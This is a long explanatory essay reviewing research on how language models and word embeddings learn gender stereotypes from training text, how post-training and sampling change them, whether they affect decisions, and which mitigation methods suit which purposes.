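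Bias fell after the swaps, although they changed less than 1% of the tokens. This is good evidence that pronouns in documents about a profession help cause a model's bias about it. But the swaps didn't remove the bias, and Nadkarni and colleagues say they had not found its only cause.

Some of the remaining bias probably came from text the model read before the restart, which still had its original pronouns. The edited documents also kept names and words like "wife", and other documents could still link a profession to women through similar jobs.

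The same researchers' work on facts makes this last route more plausible. To stop a model from learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they replaced the documents that mentioned both Paris and France. Accuracy on such facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either name, the model learned none of the facts, so documents with only one of the names had helped it learn them. In the same way, a document about nurses that never uses "she" might still strengthen the association between nurses and women.

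The pronoun experiment covers only a short, early part of training, and its result for the larger model is based on a few dozen test items. It can't show how much of the finished model's bias comes from pronouns. The model might learn the same association again from later training text.

### Ruling out a poorer model

Bias may also drop after retraining simply because the edited text was worse to learn from. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, found that models with better language ability tend to score higher for bias. The correlation was 0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones. Anything that holds back a model's learning could therefore make it look less biased.

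Trhlik and colleagues trained small models similar to BERT from scratch on about 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and speech addressed to children. One training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. Words for males made up 2.07% of the text and words for females 1.03%. To balance them, the researchers added a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger.

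For comparison, the researchers trained another model on a corpus to which they had added the same number of randomly chosen sentences, copied without changing anyone's gender. Both models lost about the same amount of language ability, but bias fell clearly in the model trained on the balanced text and only slightly in the one trained with random copies. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from balancing the genders. The result held up when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

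They tested toxic language in the same way. Deleting the 3.39% of sentences that a program had labeled toxic or hateful reduced bias more than deleting the same number of other sentences did, with a similar loss of ability. A model therefore seems to learn some of its associations about social groups from insults and abuse, which can't be found by counting pronouns beside professions. But the bias score averages two general tests that cover race and other subjects as well as gender, so neither experiment shows exactly how much gender stereotypes changed.

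### How a model can exaggerate a skew

Amplification means that a skew is stronger in a model's output than in its training data. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues found that an image-labelling system amplified the gender skew of activities such as cooking. Women outnumbered men in the training pictures of cooking, and their share was even larger in the system's labels.

A language model can exaggerate a gender association in its training text even if it has learned the proportions perfectly. Suppose 70% of the nurses in a corpus are women, and the model gives "she" a probability of 0.7 and "he" a probability of 0.3 when referring to a nurse. If the program generating text always picks the more probable word, every nurse in the output will be a woman.

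Most chatbots pick words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they lean towards the more probable ones. With *p* as the probability of "she" and *T* as the temperature, and considering only these two words, the model will write "she" this often:

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

| Temperature | Share of nurses who are women |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 77% |
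| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 99% |

Gadhia and colleagues used these four temperatures for their stories about people at work. Raising the temperature lowered the odds of a female character. The formula predicts this if the model usually made the character a woman, as it did for many of the occupations.

Training can also exaggerate the probabilities. Gadhia and colleagues cite a finding by Thaler and colleagues that an early OLMo base model amplified the links between gender and occupation in its training text. But training doesn't always amplify such links. In word2vec, "nurse" became more gendered than it was in the text, but most words, on average, did not.

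### A translator that often chose the rarer word

If a model simply copied its training text, it would give each word its most common gender in that text. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* on programs that translate spoken English into written Spanish, French or Italian. The Italian translation of "I have become a student" uses "diventato" if the speaker is a man and "diventata" if the speaker is a woman. The English words don't show which is right, though the speaker's voice may give a clue.

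The researchers chose models whose developers had trained them on a single public dataset, so they could count both forms of every word. On average, the masculine form made up between 68% and 71% of the uses, depending on the language. They concentrated on the model that got speakers' gender right most often, a design known as a Transformer. Adding up their figures for the three languages gives this:

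| | Model chose feminine | Model chose masculine | Share feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine form more common in training | 443 | 600 | 42% |
| Feminine form more common in training | 58 | 51 | 53% |

When the model chose a feminine form, that form was the rarer one in training 88% of the time. This is weak evidence against copying, because the masculine form was more common for nine out of ten words and almost any feminine choice would have been the rarer one. Comparing the two rows is a better test. The model chose the feminine only somewhat more often when it was the more common form, so how often each form of a particular word appeared in training made little difference.

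Much of this is because the model was responding to the voice. It chose the right form for 77% to 81% of the feminine words and 91% to 94% of the masculine ones. A clue in the input can therefore outweigh the training counts, but the result doesn't show what the model would do without one.

To find that out, Conti and colleagues replaced the program's internal representation of the sound with zeros and looked at the probabilities again. The average preference for masculine forms was now between 0.74 and 0.81, or odds of roughly 3 or 4 to 1, compared with a little over 2 to 1 in the training text. In models trained on the same data but with another design, the Conformer, the preference was 0.63 or 0.64, slightly weaker than in the text.

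The balance between masculine and feminine forms can differ widely between the training data and the model's predictions with and without sound, as one use of "diventata" shows. The masculine "diventato" made up 57% of the uses in training. Without sound, the Transformer gave "diventato" 85% of the probability shared by the two forms. With the speaker's voice as input, it gave 99% to the feminine "diventata". Conti and colleagues conclude that the models had learned that masculine forms are more common in general, rather than memorizing a gender for each word.

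The researchers also hid small parts of the sound to see which ones affected the model's choice of gender. Hiding the most influential parts changed the gender of 52% to 67% of the Transformer's feminine choices, depending on the language, but only 19% to 25% of its masculine ones. The model seems to default to the masculine unless it has evidence for the feminine. The most influential word was often "I", which doesn't indicate gender in writing but carries the speaker's voice when spoken.

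These models were fairly small and built for one task, and a chatbot reading text has no speaker's voice to use as a cue. But names, titles and the rest of the prompt could override the counts in the same way.

### What post-training changes

Chatbots also go through post-training, which can move their output further from the text the base model learned from. Gadhia and colleagues compared OLMo 3's base model with the versions saved after each of three post-training stages. In the first stage, the model learns from about 2.1 million examples of instructions with responses. In the second, it learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. In the third, it gets rewards for solving tasks whose answers a program can check.

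The table compares the odds of a female character after each stage with the base model's, in stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. The last two columns convert the odds into shares for two imaginary occupations, one in which the base model makes half the characters women and one in which it makes 1% of them women:

| After | Odds compared with the base model | 95% interval | Share starting from 50% | Share starting from 1% |
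|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example responses | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% | 2.3% |
| Preferred responses | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% | 2.7% |
| Checkable tasks | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% | 3.1% |

The estimate rises at every stage, but the intervals overlap so much that the increases after the first could be due to chance. The first increase is larger, but some of it might come from the wording of the prompts. The base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the beginning of a story to continue, while the later copies got a request.

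Carpenters and mechanics could stay nearly all male because tripling very small odds of a female character still gives a very small share of female characters. The odds also differed far more between occupations than they did with post-training. Across all four copies, the odds of a female character were about 1,400 times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter.

Gadhia and colleagues then looked for the cause in the 2.1 million examples. Words for women, such as "she" and "aunt", appeared 2.41 million times and words for men 2.24 million times, a difference of 7.7%. That difference is far too small for simple copying to explain why the odds more than doubled, and the examples' mentions of the occupations themselves leaned towards men.

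The examples might have worked less directly, for instance by teaching a style of story in which the hero is usually a woman. Nobody has tested this by editing the examples and repeating the training, and a related experiment suggests that doing so may be hard. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Rosser and Lee describe scoring OLMo 3's training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a particular behaviour, removing the highest-scoring ones and training again. The behaviours mostly persisted, except for refusing requests. They used a version of the training that used less compute and didn't study gender, but their result is a reason not to assume that a few examples cause each behaviour.

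When the prompt gave the person's gender, every stage of post-training made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women became only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first stage, and after the later stages they were not clearly more varied than the base model's. The base model's stories about women were already more varied than its stories about men. When the prompt left the gender open, stories about both women and men became more varied at every stage, so the difference seems to depend on the prompt stating the gender.

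Post-training might also hide an association without removing it. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) compared a model's internal numbers after sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those after sentences by beginners. This gave them a scale for the level of user expertise the model encodes. They report that users' race, gender and income could shift a model's position on this scale even when the difficulty of its answers hardly changed. The evidence on gender is weak, because the caption of their main chart reports no significant differences between men and women.

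### Working back from the output to the text

Suppose 84% of the nurses in a chatbot's stories are women, and someone wants to work out the share in its training text. Several learned probabilities could produce the same stories. The model could have learned 84%, learned 70% and be running at a temperature of 0.5, or learned 63% before post-training multiplied the odds by 3.14. The learned probability might also be higher or lower than the share in the text, as it was in the translation models.

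The ranking of actions by how strongly they are linked with women is more likely to carry over from training text to a model's stories than the percentage of women for each action. Changing the temperature or multiplying the odds of a woman by the same amount for every action doesn't alter which of two actions the model links more strongly with women. If a model's stories rank "become nurse" as more feminine than "mow lawn", its training text may well do so too, even if the model writes about far more women than the text does. A rank correlation between the two lists would therefore be a fairer comparison than the share of women for each action. But the order can change if post-training affects some actions more than others, or if the prompts contain other clues about gender.

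Anyone can compare OLMo's associations with its training text by scoring the same actions there, and a group with enough computing power can edit the text and retrain the model. The companies behind most commercial chatbots publish neither the training text nor the checkpoints. Outsiders can measure the stereotypes in those chatbots, but they have to infer the causes from experiments with open models.

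## Deciding whether to use, reduce or leave learned stereotypes

A developer who finds that a model associates mechanics with men could try to remove the association, leave it alone or put it to use. The choice depends partly on whether the model only encodes the fact that people hold the stereotype or also applies the stereotype itself. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her prepare for an interview at a garage. The association could help the chatbot warn her that the interviewer may doubt her experience, and suggest how to answer. But if the chatbot applies the stereotype to her, the same association might lead it to suggest that she apply for a job at the reception desk.

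### The case for an explicit list

Herdağdelen and Baroni argued that a system needs to know people's expectations to deal with them. They thought an AI should know, "whether it's right or wrong", that we expect women to like shopping and men to like football, but they didn't want it to have prejudices of its own. They also shared Sherron's fear that stereotypes would go unnoticed in a database unless they were recorded explicitly. With an explicit record, a developer can look up "mow lawn", see its score and stop the program from using it.

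That second argument applies better to a database, where a developer can delete an entry, than to a language model, which learns its associations from text whether or not anyone lists them. A list of stereotyped actions is still useful as a source of test cases for the model.

The main objection to storing or publishing such a list is that it may entrench the stereotypes in it. Herdağdelen and Baroni quote Sherron's warning of a "homogenizing effect", in which a program draws inferences from stereotypes and so strengthens them among its users. They took this as a reason to make stereotypes explicit, but it is also a reason not to tag actions as masculine, feminine or neutral, as they planned to do. Their raters gave "generate revenue" an average of 0.71, on the masculine side. Tagging it "masculine" makes the average opinion of a few people doing a paid online task look like a fact about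 earning money. If a website then showed business advice mainly to men, its users might come to fit the stereotype.

No one knows whether the 2011 list ever had such an effect. I think the objection is a good reason to label the entries carefully, for example as "rated slightly masculine by online workers in 2011", but a weak reason to have no list, since the same expectations are already widespread on the web.

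Finding stereotyped text is the easiest use to defend. An editor of children's reading books could list what the girls and boys do and compare those actions with people's ratings, but this requires a record of the stereotypes. Human ratings are the better choice where they exist, because the corpus scores mislabeled about three in ten gendered actions even when both corpora agreed.

Social research also needs the associations left intact. Someone studying how novels portrayed women in 1950 would lose the evidence if they corrected the associations first. Even *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, which advises against using WEAT to judge models, accepts it as a way to describe bias in human writing.

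Herdağdelen and Baroni also suggested using their method for personalized search and recommendations, where a system would act on the stereotypes it had learned. In the invented counts for "tune guitar", men made 60% of the mentions. A shop that advertised guitar tuners only to men would miss the people who made the other 40% and bother many men who don't play. A customer's past searches and purchases are a much better guide than gender.

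### Do learned associations change decisions?

A model's associations matter to a job applicant if they affect what happens to her application. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* tested for such an effect in simple programs built on word embeddings. The researchers weakened or strengthened the stereotyped associations in the embeddings, then trained programs on each version to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

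Embeddings with lower WEAT scores did not reliably produce fairer programs. For pronouns, lower scores were moderately associated with fairer programs when the embeddings came from word2vec, but not when they came from fastText, a similar method that builds words from smaller pieces. The hate-speech programs showed no consistent relationship. The researchers advised others to test the finished program instead of relying on WEAT scores.

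Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of test had measured different stereotypes. The WEAT lists concerned subjects such as mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test concerned jobs such as physician and secretary. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings for each comparison, this time also taking the WEAT words from the test of the program:

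| Test of the program | Correlation with WEAT, original word lists | Correlation with WEAT, matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and jobs | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech about men and women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

The pronoun result is good evidence that associations can affect what a program does, because the researchers changed the associations themselves. But pronouns are a favourable case for finding such an effect, because deciding whether "he" refers to the physician or the secretary is almost the same question as whether "physician" is closer to "he". Whether a tweet is hateful depends on much more than the associations of its words, and Katô and Miyao suggest this as a reason for the weak correlations. Even for pronouns, a WEAT score of zero didn't guarantee fairness, since the program's F1 was still about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences than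 on sentences that went against the stereotype.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar result in early language models. An internal measure of gender bias had correlated with the behaviour of programs, but the correlation almost disappeared when the researchers computed the measure on a different dataset ($r^2$ = 0.025). An association score may therefore predict behaviour on a closely matched task but be useless for another.

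People now adapt most models by writing a prompt, but earlier work mainly studied models that developers had trained further. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that biases in a pre-trained model can carry over to prompted tasks. How much they affect a decision probably depends on what else the prompt contains.

The most careful recent test concerns social class. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) gave eight models Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the country's elite. In one task, each model divided 100 points among levels of university prestige, or types of secondary school, based only on the surname. Seven of the eight gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, and the difference reached 62 points for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. All eight also gave elite surnames more points than other rare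 surnames, so rarity didn't explain the difference.

The same models then scored candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The candidates' records differed only in surname. For five models, including Gemini, the study ruled out an effect of elite surnames larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were less certain, but none showed a clear advantage for elite surnames.

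Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20. With so few models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so it is weak evidence. The near-zero effects on decisions are much better evidence that a model can learn a stereotype without using it.

A model that refuses to state a stereotype may still have learned it. Four of the models always declined to guess a person's background when they could, but three of those four clearly favoured elite surnames when they had to divide the points. A developer who checks only whether a model will state a stereotype could miss the association.

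Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, got a more worrying result with simulated medical decisions. Ten models had to choose between two people. In one example, they decided which of two surgeons, Jeffery or Anna, should take the "confident" role in an operation and which the "submissive" one. About 66% of the decisions followed the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The tests also covered race, religion, class and other subjects.

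Abdullah X gave the models four kinds of relevant evidence about each candidate and, in the main test, told them how to weigh it. Jia and colleagues had the models invent two people and then divide two labels between them, so the models had little besides the stereotype to base their choices on. The two studies also used different models and stereotypes. But even in the medical study, class had a strong average association (0.56) and a weak effect on decisions (0.12), while religion had a weak association (0.18) and a stronger effect (0.40).

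Jia and colleagues report that stronger associations predicted discriminatory decisions, but their figures show the opposite. For gender, the odds ratio was 0.055, so a one-point rise in the association score divided the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 18. In the earlier study by Bai and colleagues, the same rise multiplied the odds by about 2.7. Jia and colleagues suggest that strong stereotypes trigger the models' safety training. A mistake in coding the decisions could also have reversed the result, so I wouldn't use it as evidence for either view until someone has checked the coding.

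Decisions can differ by gender in more realistic tasks too. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication than men. A patient would have good reason to object to that even if no one could trace it to a word association.

The most direct way to find out whether an association affects decisions is to change it and see whether the decisions change. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) did this with three open language models in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. Reducing the models' gender associations made their later predictions about credit, employment and income fairer in most settings. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the extra training may also have changed other things in the models.

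### Do people learn stereotypes from word patterns?

Even a model that treats everyone equally could do harm if its writing taught people stereotypes. In *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, Caliskan and Lewis discuss what they call the causal embedding hypothesis, which holds that people acquire stereotypes partly from the patterns of words they hear and read. Under this hypothesis, a child could learn the stereotype that scientists are men without anyone saying so, from many sentences in which "scientist" appears near "he".

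The idea is plausible because even babies notice such patterns. At eight months, they can find the boundaries between words in continuous speech by tracking which sounds occur together. The hypothesis requires only that people use the same kind of information as word2vec, not that their brains work like it.

It predicts that people whose language contains stronger gender associations will hold stronger stereotypes. According to Caliskan and Lewis, Lewis and Lupyan (2020) tested this in 25 languages. They measured how much more closely each language's embedding linked men with careers and women with family than the reverse, and compared this with more than 650,000 results from the Implicit Association Test. The embeddings showed the stereotype in 22 of the 25 languages. The strength of the association in a language was moderately correlated with the strength of its speakers' stereotype.

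This result is only correlational. People who already hold a stereotype will express it in their writing, so the stereotypes could be causing the patterns in the text. A third factor, such as how many women have careers in a country, could affect both. Related languages such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish also share much of their history, so the 25 languages provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would.

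Grammar makes the comparison even harder. In Polish, most of the science words in one test were grammatically feminine, and the embedding seemed to link science with women until researchers removed the grammatical gender. Turkish has no gendered pronouns, and its embedding also went against the stereotype. Caliskan and Lewis suggest that Turkish speakers may specify a doctor's gender mainly when it is unexpected, as in "kadın doktor" (woman doctor). That would be the same reporting bias as in "male nurse".

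Two studies of language aimed at children have a similar limitation. Both found gender associations that children could learn, but neither measured whether children learned them. One found that popular books for children up to age five contained stronger gender associations than a comparable amount of adult fiction. The other found roughly equal associations in language aimed at children and at adults.

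An experiment could give people text with altered word patterns and then measure their stereotypes. Caliskan and Lewis, writing around 2020, knew of little work of this kind. They cite one example, a 2001 study by McDonald and Ramscar of how context affects judgments of similarity between words. A short laboratory session, however, may not provide enough text to change an association built up over a lifetime.

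Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, who compared online images with census data, also ran an experiment with 459 people. Searching Google for images of occupations strengthened participants' age-related gender bias, both in their beliefs and in their hiring preferences. This shows that online media can change expectations, but an image of an older man at work conveys a stereotype much more directly than a pattern of pronouns does.

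Experiments also suggest that children learn stereotypes from explicit statements, and there is better evidence that such statements can teach stereotypes than that word patterns can. This matters for the dispute about publishing lists, because an entry such as "generate revenue: masculine" is an explicit statement.

### Balancing the text

One way to reduce learned stereotypes is to change the training data. Swapping the pronouns in documents about jobs reduced bias in OLMo 2, and adding a gender-swapped copy of every gendered sentence reduced it in the small models trained by Trhlik and colleagues.

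Adding gender-swapped copies erases true differences along with stereotypes, unless someone decides which sentences to leave alone. Suppose a corpus contains "she became a nurse" nine times and "he became a nurse" once. With the copies added, it contains each sentence ten times. "Become nurse" would then score exactly zero in the 2011 count, but so would "become pregnant". Swapping only the pronouns, however, leaves other clues to gender, such as names.

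The model trained on the balanced text also learned some aspects of language more slowly, but nearly caught up with longer training. Trhlik and colleagues instead had another model rewrite the text, changing people's gender and race at random. This reduced bias more than adding copies did, and slightly improved language ability.

Rewriting doesn't always work as well. When the researchers had Llama 3.3, a much larger model, rewrite toxic sentences in polite language, bias fell surprisingly little, though deleting those sentences had clearly reduced it. They suggest the rewriting may have introduced Llama's own style and biases.

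Only someone who can afford to train a model can use this remedy. Trhlik and colleagues say that models larger than theirs would need separate tests.

### Removing the gender direction

It is much cheaper to edit a finished embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing the part of each word's vector that lies along the gender direction. With $g$ as the gender direction, the new vector is

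$$\vec w\,'=\vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g$$

Here $\vec w\cdot g$ is the word's projection. The method then scales the new vector to length 1. It leaves words such as "king" and "mother" gendered, so someone has to decide which words have a gender by definition.

Here is the subtraction for four words with invented vectors, where the first number is the gender direction:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
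| nurse | (−0.5, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) |
| receptionist | (−0.4, 0.7, 0.1) | (0, 0.7, 0.1) |
| mechanic | (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.2, 0.8) |
| welder | (0.4, 0.1, 0.7) | (0, 0.1, 0.7) |

All four words now score zero for gender, but "nurse" still has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with "receptionist" and only 0.47 with "mechanic". The formula removed only the gender score, so the stereotypically female jobs remain close together because of the other things they have in common.

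Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found this on a large scale in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words in an embedding, removed the gender direction, and had a program sort the words into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the original genders of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A program that learns from such an embedding could still treat "nurse" like other words that were feminine before the removal.

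*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* cites this finding as a reason to expect that removing the gender direction would improve WEAT scores without making programs fairer. The study instead used methods that changed which words were close together.

Some grouping of jobs is legitimate, since nurses and receptionists may both work in clinics. Separating every pair of jobs that women often do would remove much of what makes an embedding useful. Gonen and Goldberg showed that a gender score of zero is poor evidence that the gender information is gone.

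Trhlik and colleagues tested two similar methods on language models. One finds several gender directions in a model's internal numbers and subtracts them. The other repeatedly trains a program to detect gender and removes the direction it used. Both reduced the models' overall bias scores when aimed at gender. The effect on language ability varied. With the second method, a model with little training lost some ability, BERT had no severe loss, and a model trained for very long on a small corpus improved. Both methods remove only the gender information that a straight line can separate, and more flexible programs can often still recover gender from what remains.

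### Instructing or retraining a model

Anyone who uses a chatbot can ask it to be fair. In the study by Jia and colleagues, such an instruction lowered GPT-4o's average score on a medical version of the word-labeling test by 0.26. DeepSeek-V3's average fell by a similar amount (0.24), but that drop could have been due to chance. Having GPT-4o review and correct DeepSeek's answers worked better, lowering the average by 0.47.

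That reduction is about as large as DeepSeek's average score in the main experiment. But the review reduced bias in only 75% of the categories, so an average near zero could include some stereotypes that remained and others that reversed. Jia and colleagues also tested these remedies on word associations, not medical decisions, so the results don't show that patients would get fairer treatment. An instruction doesn't change the model itself, and the next user may not include it.

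Further training changes the model. Arzaghi and colleagues used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", to which a model could answer "women" or "men". If it gives "women" a probability of 0.3 and "men" 0.1, their shares are 75% and 25%, a gap of 0.5. The training tries to close such gaps by minimizing a total with four parts:

$$L=-\lambda_1L_{\text{unlearn}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{learn}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{gap}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{norm}}$$

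The first part makes the stereotyped answer less probable, and the second makes the other answer more probable. These two alone could push the model past equality into the opposite stereotype, so the third penalizes any difference between the two probabilities. The fourth penalizes changes in how the model responds to neutral text. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each part counts.

The researchers report no significant loss of accuracy in the later predictions. Combining this training with task-specific remedies, such as swapping genders in the task's data, made the predictions fairer still.

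This method changes the association itself, so it removes some knowledge to keep the model from using it. Equal probabilities are a sensible target when a question has no good answer, but applying the same training to "Who is more often a nurse?" would teach the model a wrong answer to a factual question. Post-training that teaches a model when to use what it knows would avoid this, but the association may reappear in situations the training didn't cover.

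The loss of accuracy also varies between training methods. Trhlik and colleagues compared methods on BERT and two smaller models. Further training with a penalty for stereotyped pronouns reduced bias the most but also harmed language ability the most. Further training on text with swapped genders harmed it less. They measured language ability with tests of grammar and basic knowledge of the world, so a company would still need to test the model on the tasks its customers care about.

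### Choosing by purpose

For decisions about individuals, the best evidence comes from comparing cases that differ only in gender. Deleting names and pronouns from an application is sensible where gender is irrelevant, but it may not be enough, because a women's college or a netball team can also reveal the applicant's gender. In medicine, gender is sometimes relevant, and removing it could lead to worse treatment.

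| Purpose | What to do with the stereotypes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Study how text portrays men and women | leave them as they are | people's ratings and, where possible, records of behaviour |
| Find stereotyped passages | keep a list, labeled as people's opinions | whether readers agree about the passages it finds |
| Recommend products or articles | use each person's own choices instead | whether men and women with the same history get the same suggestions |
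| Make or support decisions about people | keep them out of the decision; remove gender where it is irrelevant | matched cases that differ only in gender |
| Write stories | instruct or retrain the model | who the characters are and what they do |
| Train a new model | balance the text, if affordable | language ability, factual answers and the finished application |
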